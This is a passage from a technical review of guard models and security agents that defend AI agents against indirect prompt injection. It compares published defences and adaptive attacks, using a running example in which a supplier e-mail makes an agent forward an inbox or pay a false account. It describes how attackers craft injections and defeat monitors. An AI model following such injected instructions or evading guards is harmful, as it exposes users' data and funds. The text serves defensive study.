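DataSentinel builds on an older method, known-answer detection, which checks whether untrusted content distracts the guard from a trivial task instead of asking the guard to judge the content. The program picks a secret key, such as seven random letters, and tells the guard to repeat the key once while ignoring the text that follows, which is the untrusted content. If the key appears in the guard's output, the program treats the content as clean. Otherwise it flags the content, because the guard has probably followed an instruction in it.

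A standard model is poorly suited to this job. If it resists injections well, it repeats the key and the attack goes unnoticed. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the guard to be more easily misled, which is the reverse of what anyone wants from an agent. Let the loss be a number that is small when the guard's output is close to the key. Training lowers the value of

β × (average loss on clean text) − (average loss on contaminated text),

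where β sets the weight of avoiding false alarms. The first term teaches the guard to repeat the key when the text is harmless, and the second teaches it to lose the key when the text contains an injection.

A simulated attacker generates the contaminated texts by searching for injections that leave the key in the guard's output and still make the main model do the attacker's task. Training alternates between improving these injections and retraining the guard on them. Three rounds with 500 summarisation examples were enough, and took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent.

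Liu and colleagues tested the guard on seven kinds of text task, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, with 35,700 contaminated texts from nine existing attacks. The guard missed at most 7% of attacks in any combination of tasks and raised one false alarm in 700 harmless texts. Known-answer detection without the fine-tuning flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of attacks. A guard with one billion parameters did almost as well as Mistral-7B and cut the time per check to 0.7 seconds.

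These were single tasks for a language model, with no tools. When Shi and colleagues tested DataSentinel on AgentDojo, it missed nearly half of the attacks, possibly because its training texts were short news items, while AgentDojo's tool results are often long records in which the injection tries to trigger a tool call. Shi and colleagues also developed PromptArmor, so an independent test would be welcome, but the gap is too large to ignore. DataSentinel also gives only a verdict on the whole item, so the agent may lose data it needs even when the alarm is correct.

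The method works only if the attacker's text distracts the guard from its job. In case B, the e-mail contains a false number and no instruction, so the guard repeats the key and the invoice passes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness when the attacker wants the same kind of task done with a different result. In one such adaptive test, on sentiment analysis, the guard missed 87% of attacks.

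### Pipelines with a safeguard agent

Several proposals assign security to one agent in a team. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (Fasha, Sowan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Open Web Application Security Project's list of the ten main risks to such applications. Its design uses AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for conversations between agents, and has three members. A commander agent passes messages, a business agent does the work, and a security agent checks messages against the organisation's written policies, which it looks up in a document store.

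1. The user sends a request to the commander, which forwards it to the security agent.
2. The security agent checks the request against the policies and reports back. The commander then rejects the request and tells the user which policy it violates, or passes it to the business agent.
3. The business agent prepares an answer, drawing on company documents if necessary.
4. The commander sends the answer to the security agent for a second check.
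5. If the answer fails, the commander asks the business agent for another one and points out the violations. This can repeat up to a preset number of times.
6. Once the security agent approves, the commander sends the answer to the user.

Even a request that passes the first time needs at least three model calls where a plain agent might need one, and each rejected answer adds two more. For indirect prompt injection, the larger problem is that the workflow has no step for checking the documents that the business agent retrieves. The security agent reads only the user's request and the business agent's answer. In the invoice example, the user's request is harmless and the supplier's e-mail goes straight to the business agent. The security agent next sees an answer to the user, and it might never see the forwarded inbox.

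Fasha and colleagues offer almost no evidence that the design works. They gave five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, a policy with two articles and one sample request, in which a user openly asks for a username and password. One article forbids this, and all five chatbots identified the violation. Fasha and colleagues also print the end of an AutoGen conversation in which an agent correctly answers a question about a university's data policy. Neither trial includes an attack or runs the three agents together. The researchers call the design an initial blueprint and leave building and testing it to future work.

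*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tests two pipelines that use security agents. In one, a coordinator screens the user's input before the main model sees it, and in the other, a guard checks the main model's answer before the user sees it. The main models were ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, both several years old. The paper reports an attack success rate of 0% across 400 runs, but 200 of those runs had no defence and another 100 used a rule-based filter. Only the remaining 100 runs, 50 for each design, tested the agents.

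The rule-based filter, whose patterns came from the same collection of attacks, also had a 0% attack success rate, so the experiment can't show that agents improve on a list of rules. Each design faced only 15 distinct attacks, and even if all fifty runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. All the attacks were static texts submitted as user input. Hossain and colleagues report that the pipelines kept working normally for harmless requests, but they give no false positive rate and leave indirect and adaptive attacks to later research.

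### When the attack misleads the guard

A security agent reads the same hostile text as the agent it protects, so an attacker can write instructions for it too. *AgentArmor* (2025) argues that defences that work on a model's prompts and outputs are easy to defeat because they still rely on a language model, which attackers can target with their text. Although the paper promotes a rival approach, which analyses the agent's actions, its reasoning is sound.

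PromptArmor shows that a guard model can read injected instructions without following them. As an undefended agent, GPT-4.1 let attackers reach 54.5% of their goals, but as a guard it missed only 0.13% of the same attacks. A model that follows an injected instruction while doing a task can evidently still recognise it when asked to look for it. However, these attacks all targeted the agent, and an attacker who knows about the guard has a reason to try to influence both.

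*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no model in a system should be trusted by default and that every model's output may be malicious, since one compromised model can pass an attack to the next. For a guard, this leads to several precautions, which are based more on the principle of least privilege than on experiments.

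The guard should have no tools. PromptArmor and DataSentinel need none, because they only read and return text. An injection that takes over such a guard can make it return a wrong answer but can't make it send an e-mail. For the same reason, the guard's context window should contain no secrets that the check doesn't require, such as passwords or customer records. The user's request may also be private, so showing it to the guard is a trade-off, though the risk is small if the guard's output never leaves the program. DataSentinel needs a secret key, but the program can choose a new one for each check so that a leaked key is useless.

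The form of the guard's output determines how much harm a misled guard can do:

| Guard's output | What reaches the agent | Worst result if an attack misleads the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The original item or nothing | A hostile item passes, or a harmless one is lost |
| Passage to delete, as in PromptArmor | The original minus the passage | A hostile passage stays, or harmless words disappear |
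| Rewritten text, as in the tool-output firewall | Text that the guard wrote | The agent reads anything the attacker can make the guard write |

A guard's yes-or-no verdict carries only one bit, so an attacker can't use it to pass an instruction to the agent. At worst, the agent reads what it would have read without a guard. PromptArmor's guard writes free text, but the program uses that text only to find words to delete. This is almost as safe, although deleting a word such as "not" can change a sentence's meaning. The search also allows any characters between the matching words, so it may sometimes delete harmless text along with them.

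A text rewritten by the guard is riskier because it gives an attacker a way to influence the agent through the guard, and the agent may trust it more than the original. Ordinary code can reduce this risk by checking that every sentence in the cleaned version also occurs in the original. The program should keep the provenance label "supplier" on the result and put the guard's explanation in a log, not in the agent's context window. In Fasha and colleagues' design, however, the commander passes the security agent's comments on a rejected answer back to the business agent. A fixed list of violation codes would serve the same purpose.

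Running the security agent on a different model from the main agent's is the most debatable precaution. A text tuned to mislead one model may fail against another, but Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in both roles and no attack succeeded, so static attacks don't reveal any need for a second model. A second model may also come from a second supplier, which then gains access to the company's mail. Using different models reduces the risk that both fail on the same text but doesn't remove it. Help Net Security recommends attacking the defensive layer during security tests, which would at least show whether the two models fail together.

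### Failing open or failing closed

Guards also fail for ordinary reasons. The supplier's service may be down, the queue may be too long, the content may exceed the guard's limit, or the model may decline to answer or reply in the wrong format. A program fails open if it passes unchecked content in such cases, and fails closed if it holds the content back.

Developers can decide without noticing whether an item gets through when the guard gives no clear answer. If the program blocks an item only when the guard answers "yes", then an empty reply or an apology lets the item through. DataSentinel does the opposite and treats any output without the key as an alarm. PromptArmor needs an explicit rule for when the guard reports an injection but paraphrases it, because the search then finds nothing to delete, and passing the item on would mean ignoring an alarm. Fasha and colleagues don't say what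 should happen if the security agent stops responding or the business agent uses up its permitted attempts.

Failing open and failing closed can be roughly compared by their average cost per item. Failing open costs p × s × L, where p is the chance that an unchecked item is an attack, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and L is the loss if it does. Failing closed costs D, the cost of holding the item until the guard recovers. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, and an attack has an even chance of succeeding and causing a $40,000 loss, failing open costs $2 per item. Holding an invoice until the afternoon may well cost less than that, while delaying an answer that an employee is waiting for may cost more.

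But an attacker may have caused the failure. Anyone who can e-mail the company can send many messages, or very long ones. At 1.6 seconds per check, one copy of the guard can handle 2,250 items an hour, and a flood of messages would soon exceed that. If the program fails open, the attacker can overload the guard and then send the real attack unchecked. If one unchecked item in ten is hostile during such an overload, the average cost in the example rises from $2 to $2,000 per item. The decision to fail open therefore shouldn't be based on the ordinary base rate of hostile items.

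If the guard fails closed, an attacker can use the same flood to stop the assistant from working. Wang and colleagues found no protection against this among the 41 defences they reviewed, although researchers have shown attacks that trap agents in endless loops or disrupt their reasoning until they stop being useful. A guard that reasons at length before it answers could be vulnerable to the same attacks. Eight of the 41 defences also reject the entire run when they detect an attack, so a single hostile e-mail can block the user's whole task even when the guard works perfectly.

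Limits on each sender reduce both problems. The program can cap message length, set a time limit for each check and give each supplier a separate share of the guard's capacity, so that one flooded mailbox doesn't delay everyone else's invoices. When the guard is unavailable, a fast classifier can take over for items that can only affect a summary, while anything that could lead to a payment waits for the guard or a person. Someone needs to check the queue of waiting items, or employees will start bypassing the guard by pasting invoices into the assistant by hand.

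## Security agents that check the agent's actions against the user's request

A security agent can judge whether a tool call the agent proposes serves the user's request, whereas a guard that screens content has to decide whether a text looks like an attack. In the invoice example, the program would hold a call to the send-mail tool while the security agent compares it with "Pay today's supplier invoice." Even if the e-mail looked innocent, the request doesn't require sending the inbox to an outside address.

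### Why the action can reveal what the text hides

Attackers can word an instruction in countless ways, but the agent still has to take the same action for the attack to succeed. An example from He and colleagues got past PromptArmor. The text describes a procedure for new employees that sends the messages from every Slack channel to an outside website for an audit. It contains no override phrase and reads like company policy. The resulting tool call is much easier to judge because it posts the company's messages to an outside website, which the user never requested.

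A tool call is also quicker to inspect than a contract or a web page, since it consists of a tool's name and a few values. But a guard that checks only tool calls can't prevent harm that doesn't involve one. For example, if an injection makes the agent write a misleading summary, the summary goes straight to the user. He et al. exclude such attacks from their scope.

The guard also needs something to compare the call with. Researchers have used a separate model's judgement of the user's goal, a prediction of the tools that the task requires, or a second run of the agent under changed conditions. Asking the agent why it proposed the call is unsafe, as He and colleagues point out, because a hijacked model can invent a justification.

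### Comparing each step with the user's goal

*The Task Shield* (2024), by Jia, Wu and colleagues, describes an alignment check that works while the agent runs. A language model extracts the instructions behind the agent's next steps and scores how much each one contributes to the user's goals. Task Shield blocks steps that don't contribute. The agent can still take useful steps the user never mentioned, such as looking up a supplier before paying an invoice. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, also compares each step with the user's goal.

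*The Task Shield* reports better results on AgentDojo than earlier defences, but its evaluation covers only one family of models because the many model queries were expensive. It acknowledges that a weaker model might be worse at extraction and scoring.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the rival guard AgentSentry, later tested Task Shield against three kinds of static attack. They used a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield reduced the average attack success rate from 26.2% to 4.9%. It intervened in 22 of the 97 harmless tasks, and utility without an attack fell from 78.4% to 71.1%. Under attack, utility rose from 50.4% to 53.1%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many model calls Task Shield adds.

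Task Shield was less effective against attack texts that resemble a tool's documentation than against texts that openly claim urgency. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the documentation-style attack succeeded in 12.1% of cases, and the agent completed only 11.4% of the users' tasks. When an instruction looks like a normal step in the procedure, Task Shield either accepts it or blocks so much that the task fails.

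The three kinds of attack are hard to compare directly because each seems to have been tested on a different part of the benchmark. The published percentages fit 665, 140 and 144 cases, which add up to 949. Some of an attack's apparent strength may therefore come from the tasks it was tested on.

### Comparing each call with a plan

An alignment check relies on a model's judgement at every step. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, replace part of that judgement with a fixed comparison:

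1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It lists the tool calls that the task should require, with their arguments, which are the values to run each tool with.
2. The agent works as usual, but the program holds each call it proposes and compares it with the list.
3. If the tool and its arguments match an entry, the call goes ahead. If the tool isn't on the list at all, the program blocks the call.
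4. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless. It reads the request, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning.

For the invoice, the planner might list a mail search, a supplier lookup and a payment. A call to the send-mail tool would fail at step 3. The e-mail can't change the list because the planner never reads it, but a poisoned tool description could.

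Step 4 is more exposed because the arguments and reasoning come from an agent that has already read the untrusted content, so they could carry the attacker's words to the model that checks them. Gong and Deng argue that format checks on the arguments would stop most such text, but they don't test this, and a format check does little for a free-text field such as a message body.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent, the planner and the verifier. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with a false positive rate of 1.49%. The starting rate is artificially high because they instructed the agent to carry out any command in a tool's result, so that they could measure the guard's effect separately from the model's own resistance to attacks. Even with this instruction, attacks that cause direct harm,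 such as transferring money, succeeded only 56.9% of the time without the guard, compared with 88.7% for attacks that steal data.

The fixed comparison alone also stopped every attack, but it flagged 27.0% of harmless cases in the direct-harm group and 38.0% in the data-theft group, often over trivial differences such as whether a date range contained an underscore. Adding the verifier at step 4 cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.3%. PlanGuard adds one model call for the plan and another whenever arguments differ. Gong and Deng don't report the delay or the share of tasks the agent completed, so the false positive rate is the only evidence of how much the guard disrupts legitimate use.

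InjecAgent may also be unusually easy for PlanGuard. It has 17 tools for the users' tasks and a separate list of 62 for the attackers' goals. If the lists rarely overlap, PlanGuard can stop almost any attack by checking only the tool's name, and the result is weak evidence that it would stop an attack that uses the expected tool with different arguments.

A plan based only on the request can also fail on a longer task. If the supplier's e-mail says that the invoice is in a shared folder, the agent needs a file tool that the planner had no reason to list. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *ActGuard* that complete plans matched the agent's actual run only 10% to 16% of the time without an attack, and never under attack. Predictions of just the next tool were right 59% to 72% of the time without an attack, partly because a short prediction has fewer chances to be wrong.

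ActGuard therefore has the agent predict one to three likely tools for the following step each time it proposes a call. The agent makes these predictions after reading earlier tool results, so an injection could influence them. They are not a list of permitted tools, because the agent may need to change course after reading a new result. Every call undergoes a check, whether or not the agent predicted the tool:

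1. The program splits the earlier tool results into passages of about 80 to 180 characters.
2. If the agent proposes a tool it didn't predict, the program finds the five passages most closely related to the call and measures how strongly each one favoured the unexpected tool.
3. If the agent did predict the tool, the program looks for the source of the arguments instead, because an attacker may keep the expected tool and change only an address.
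4. A verifier model reads the selected passages and their neighbours together with the user's request. If it finds an injection, the program masks those passages and the agent proposes a new call, which undergoes the same check.

The measurement in step 2 temporarily removes a passage, s, and compares the probabilities of the proposed tool and the most likely predicted one. Leaving out a correction for the length of the tools' names, the score is

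Δ(s) = log [P(proposed) / P(proposed without s)] − log [P(predicted) / P(predicted without s)].

Suppose removing a passage lowers the send-mail tool's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the supplier lookup's from 0.2 to 0.6. The score, using natural logarithms, is 1.79 + 1.10 = 2.89. Any passage that scores above zero goes to the verifier.

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 harmless tasks and 560 attack cases. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, and some contain legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives percentages without and with ActGuard.

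| Agent model | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 → 48.3 | 35.4 → 47.5 | 51.1 → 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 → 26.7 | 7.7 → 26.1 | 14.1 → 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 → 60.0 | 67.7 → 57.5 | 5.4 → 0.0 |

The benefit depends heavily on the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard stopped nearly all the attacks and the agent completed more tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest and most capable of the three, resisted most attacks without ActGuard, and eliminating the rest lowered its utility by ten percentage points. Gemini's improvement when there was no attack can't come from stopping attacks. More likely, having to plan the next step helps that model with the task itself.

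When Wang and colleagues removed the check on arguments, the attack success rate on one part of AgentDyn rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. They don't report how often ActGuard interferes with a harmless task, but 87.5% of the passages that the default verifier flagged were real injections. That proportion would be far lower in an office where attacks are rare.

ActGuard raised the average time per task from 54 to 106 seconds and token use by about a quarter. It isn't clear which agent these figures describe, because the paper attributes them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lists them beside GPT-4o-mini's success rates.

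### Rerunning the agent to find the cause of a call

An attacker can also make a harmful call seem relevant to the task, for example by claiming that company rules require a copy of the inbox before any payment. A model that judges whether the call is plausible might approve it. Causal checks instead rerun the agent with either the request or the content changed, to find out which produced the call.

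MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time on the same content with the user's request masked. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the content alone was enough to produce it. In case A, the agent might propose forwarding the inbox even when the invoice request is masked, but it should propose the payment only when it can see that request.

AttriGuard, the guard that He and colleagues developed, keeps the request and weakens the content:

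1. When the agent proposes a tool call, a language model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and turns commands to the reader into statements about what the text says.
2. The program gives the agent the same request and the same record of its past actions, but with the rewritten results, and has it propose its next calls again. These calls don't run.
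3. If the original tool is missing from the new proposals, the program blocks the call. If the tool and its arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.
4. When the program blocks a call, it gives the agent an empty result with a warning and lets it continue the task.

Both runs share the same past actions because small, harmless differences could otherwise accumulate until the runs no longer matched. The agent still does the real work from the original content because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 54.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 67.0% under the normal design.

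They define the influence of the content on a call, c, as its control effect:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original content, and p₀ is the probability when the content can supply facts but not direct the agent. If the probability of forwarding the inbox falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability of the payment falls from 0.95 to 0.90, it is only about 0.05. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard simply observes whether the call survives a rerun.

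He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four static attack templates. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate fell from 16.9% to zero, and utility without an attack rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate fell from 15.5% to zero, but utility fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. Tasks took about three times as long, at 32 and 41 seconds respectively. Each step requires at least one model call to rewrite new content and another to rerun the agent, plus a third if a model has to compare arguments. They did not report a false positive rate.

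After each tool result, AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the content tries to direct the agent. The model must copy out any passages that do so and name the action they would cause. AgentSentry deletes those passages, then reruns the agent on the cleaned content, once with the user's request and once with the fixed question.

The most important comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the content:

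S = p(call | request, original content) − p(call | request, cleaned content).

With one run per condition, each p is either 0 or 1. An S of 1 means that the agent no longer proposed the call once the passages were removed. AgentSentry treats the call as hijacked only if the action named in answer to the fixed question also disappears. It also looks for a trend over the last three tool results and for calls that match an action it identified earlier, because an injection may take effect several steps after the agent reads it.

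After an alarm, AgentSentry lets the agent continue from the cleaned content. In one test, a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread mail, forward it and delete the sent message. AgentSentry let the agent look up a contact and create the lunch appointment the user had requested, but intervened when the agent tried to open the mail. In 560 office cases with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92.3% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.4% when Zhang and colleagues made AgentSentry stop the task at each alarm, and no attack succeeded in either setup.

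Zhang and colleagues compared these guards in the same AgentDojo test they used for Task Shield. The next table gives percentages for Qwen3-Max. The results under attack are averages over the three kinds of attack.

| Guard | Utility without an attack | Harmless tasks interrupted | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 33.2 |
| Task Shield | 76.3 | 12.4 | 50.3 | 5.7 |
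| MELON | 74.2 | 14.4 | 41.1 | 1.7 |
| AttriGuard | 76.3 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 7.3 |
| AgentSentry | 80.4 | 4.1 | 82.5 | 0.0 |

AgentSentry did best of the four guards in every column, though its utility without an attack was about five percentage points below that of the undefended agent. No attack succeeded against it with GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo either, but its lead in utility over AttriGuard was much smaller with GPT-4o, at 1.8 percentage points. With zero successes in 949 cases, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0 and the time from 17 to 38 seconds.

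The developers of one guard ran this comparison, so the rivals' figures call for some caution. He et al. found no successful attacks against AttriGuard, but they used different models and had removed 62 of 944 cases they considered outside its purpose. Those cases make up 6.6% of the total and could explain much of the discrepancy if most of them succeed. Results for MELON also vary with the agent. In tests by He et al., attacks against it succeeded 0.3% of the time with Gemini and 10.5% with Llama. All these attacks were static, and several of the guards do far worse against adaptive ones.

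Longer tasks are harder even for AgentSentry. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks that unfold over three to 24 documents or other items. Of these, 11 got past AgentSentry and 71 got past AttriGuard. In half of the attacks, the agent sent the requested message to the right person, but the attacker had made it collect material from places the user never mentioned. The final call looks correct, so the problem is visible only in what the agent read earlier. Without the check for trends, 43 of these 48 attacks got past AgentSentry, up from 7.

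### The invoice example

The next table shows how each guard should treat the two versions of the invoice e-mail, based on its design.

| Guard | Case A: forwarding the inbox | Case B: paying the false account |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Doesn't contribute to paying the invoice, so the program blocks it | Contributes to the user's goal, so it goes ahead |
| PlanGuard | The send-mail tool isn't in the plan, so the program blocks it | The payment tool is in the plan, and a model judges the account number without knowing the right one |
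| ActGuard | The verifier finds the instruction and the program masks it | The verifier finds the account number and accepts it as a payment detail |
| MELON | The call appears without the user's request, so the program blocks it | The call appears only with the request, so it goes ahead |
| AttriGuard | The call disappears when the content loses its commands | The number survives as a fact, so the payment goes ahead |
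| AgentSentry | The call disappears when the program deletes the instruction | There is no instruction to delete, so the payment goes ahead |

These guards handle case A well because forwarding the inbox has nothing to do with the request. In case B, the user asked for a payment but named neither an amount nor an account, so a guard that compares the payment with the request has nothing to check the number against.

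The developers largely acknowledge this. Gong and Deng say that when a user asks the agent to pay a bill in an e-mail, their planner can confirm that a payment is appropriate but can't verify its arguments. The instructions to ActGuard's verifier include a nearly identical case, where the user asks to pay a bill and a passage supplies the account, as an example of harmless content. Zhang and colleagues write that rerunning the agent doesn't establish whether a plausible value is true, and false recipients presented as ordinary facts got past AgentSentry in their tests.

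A guard can still catch some attacks on the details of a payment. If the e-mail contains the supplier's real account number and a hidden instruction to use another one, AttriGuard's rerun may return the real number. The arguments would then differ, so the program would refer the call to a model. If the user asks to pay an invoice for $4,000, an alignment check can catch a payment of $40,000. In case B, the only account number the agent has read is false, so the company still needs the rule in code that compares the number with the supplier record.

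### Requests that leave the decision to the e-mail

Suppose the user had written "Do what the supplier's e-mail says," and the e-mail asks for payment and a copy of the past month's correspondence. The supplier might need both, or an attacker might have added the second item. The user's request authorises both, so a security agent that checks actions against that request can't tell whether the second item came from an attacker.

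Each kind of check fails differently when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an e-mail. An alignment check accepts every instruction, because following the e-mail is the user's goal. PlanGuard's planner can't see the e-mail, so it can list little beyond opening it, and the program then blocks the legitimate payment along with everything else. When AttriGuard and AgentSentry weaken or delete the instructions, the legitimate calls may disappear too. A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because neither the request nor the call shows what the user would have approved.

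He and colleagues call such requests pure explicit delegation and exclude them from the scope of their defence. The term applies only when the user has authorised the content to determine completely the action or critical value that the attacker wants. If a user asks the agent to read a web page and write to Alice if it is in English and to Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of the two receives the message. The user has not authorised it to add Carol, so a guard can still object to a message addressed to her.

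Some requests authorise a kind of action without specifying its limits. A user who asks an agent to research a supplier probably expects it to open pages not named in the request. The few adaptive attacks that got past AttriGuard all exploited this by making a visit to the attacker's website look like a way to find more information. A strict guard would block such visits, but also many useful ones.

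Few of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks are purely open requests, since He and colleagues removed only four tasks, including some they excluded for other reasons. People who use an assistant to save time may make such requests more often. An assistant that processes new mail overnight is an even harder case, because it may have only a standing instruction to deal with whatever arrives.

The guard then needs another standard, which a company could supply in advance, such as a rule that correspondence never leaves the company without approval. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. For the supplier's e-mail, the program could list the payment and the copy of the correspondence separately, so that the user could approve one and refuse the other. This works only if the user reads the list carefully, and the user would not notice a false account number without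 knowing the right one.

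## How guard models perform against attackers who adapt

Most of the attacks described so far were static, but a real attacker has no reason to stop when one text fails. A more realistic test lets the attacker know something about the defence, see some result from each attempt and try many times. The attack success rate in such tests is often the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, so it can be far higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

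### What the attacker knows, sees and can afford

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because a design rarely stays secret for long. Tests vary more in what the attacker can observe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to a text would affect the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only submit texts and sees either the probabilities behind each answer or just the answer.

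Someone attacking the office assistant would probably have the lowest level of access. They couldn't see how a guard scored an e-mail, but would know the attack had worked if money arrived. However, anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or Protect AI's classifier. An attacker who suspects that the company uses one of them can practise on a private copy, with full access and no limit on attempts, before sending the first e-mail.

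Two studies gave their attackers different resources from those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an automated attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used teams of agents that share notes on what has worked.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence | Feedback on each try | Tries |
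|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, automated search | None in one test of MELON, full details in another | The agent's output, a rating from a critic model and, for classifiers, the guard's score | Up to 800 per case |
| Nasr and colleagues, human contest | Not told whether a defence was active | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | As many as each person chose to make |
| Ma and colleagues | Only the general families of defence | The number of user tasks in which the text succeeded | Six revisions of each text |
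| Kurakin and colleagues | No guard in the main tests | A score with partial credit | Up to 320 per case |

Changing any one of these conditions can change the result. For example, the search succeeded more often against MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request, when it had information about the defense. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it succeeded in 76% of cases without that information and in 95% with the MELON paper and code.

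Kurakin and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed when the attacker gets more tries. In each of 100 test cases, the attacker tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models they attacked, 13% of the attacks succeeded within 150 tries and 34% within the full budget. Stopping at 150 tries would have understated the success rate by more than half.

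The attacker's skill had an even larger effect. Within 150 tries, 24% of the attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded when the attacking agents ran on an older Flash model, and 66% succeeded when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models in this test and failed only against copies of itself. A guard's test results can therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the guard and the agent stay the same.

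Extra feedback usually helps the attacker, but not always. When the attacker could read the target's reasoning, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 27% to 39%. But when Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt had failed and what score PIGuard had given it, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on passing the filter and wrote texts that no longer influenced the agent. The main difficulty a guard adds is that an attack must both pass the filter and influence the agent.

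### White-box attacks on eight defences

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first adaptive tests of defences for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent. They had the strongest form of access, the parameters of both the agent and the guard, so they could search for a single text that worked on both. Each defence let through more than half of the attacks.

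Static attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the tested agents, based on Llama 3 8B, even when it had no defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often against a defended agent than static attacks did against an undefended one. Protect AI's classifier detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the revised attacks against one agent and 10% of those against the other.

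These agents ran on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and now old. Kurakin and colleagues cite later work showing that such attacks are less effective on larger, more recent models. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences affected harmless tasks. Their result shows how badly a guard can fail when the attacker has a copy of the whole system, but it is weaker evidence about the risk to a company that uses a hosted model.

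### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Two of the defences protect against jailbreaks, and several others change the agent's prompt or training. Six are guards described in earlier sections.

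A search program attacked five of these guards. In each round, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, the program ran the new versions against the guarded agent, and the most promising ones became the starting point for the next round. The researchers used 80 AgentDojo cases from the office, Slack and travel settings. They left out the banking setting because they considered it less realistic, so the tests include nothing like the invoice payment.

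The next table gives the results as percentages, except for the median number of tries, which covers only successful searches. Utility is the share of harmless tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Guard | Static attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 | 74 |
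| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 | 39 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 | 58 |

The static results predicted the adaptive ones poorly. PIGuard and MELON both stopped every static attack, but the adaptive search defeated PIGuard in 71% of cases and MELON in 89%. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, no static attack succeeded even without a guard, so static tests on that agent could not show whether a guard worked.

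PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt it would keep this advantage if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. Prompt Guard hardly affected utility, but it stopped few attacks of either kind. Meta reported a much stronger result from its own AgentDojo test, and a different threshold or attack text may account for the gap.

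With GPT-5 Mini, Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard gave no measurable protection. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with Protect AI's classifier, but this doesn't show that it made the agent less safe, because the researchers left some of the attacker's goals out of that test.

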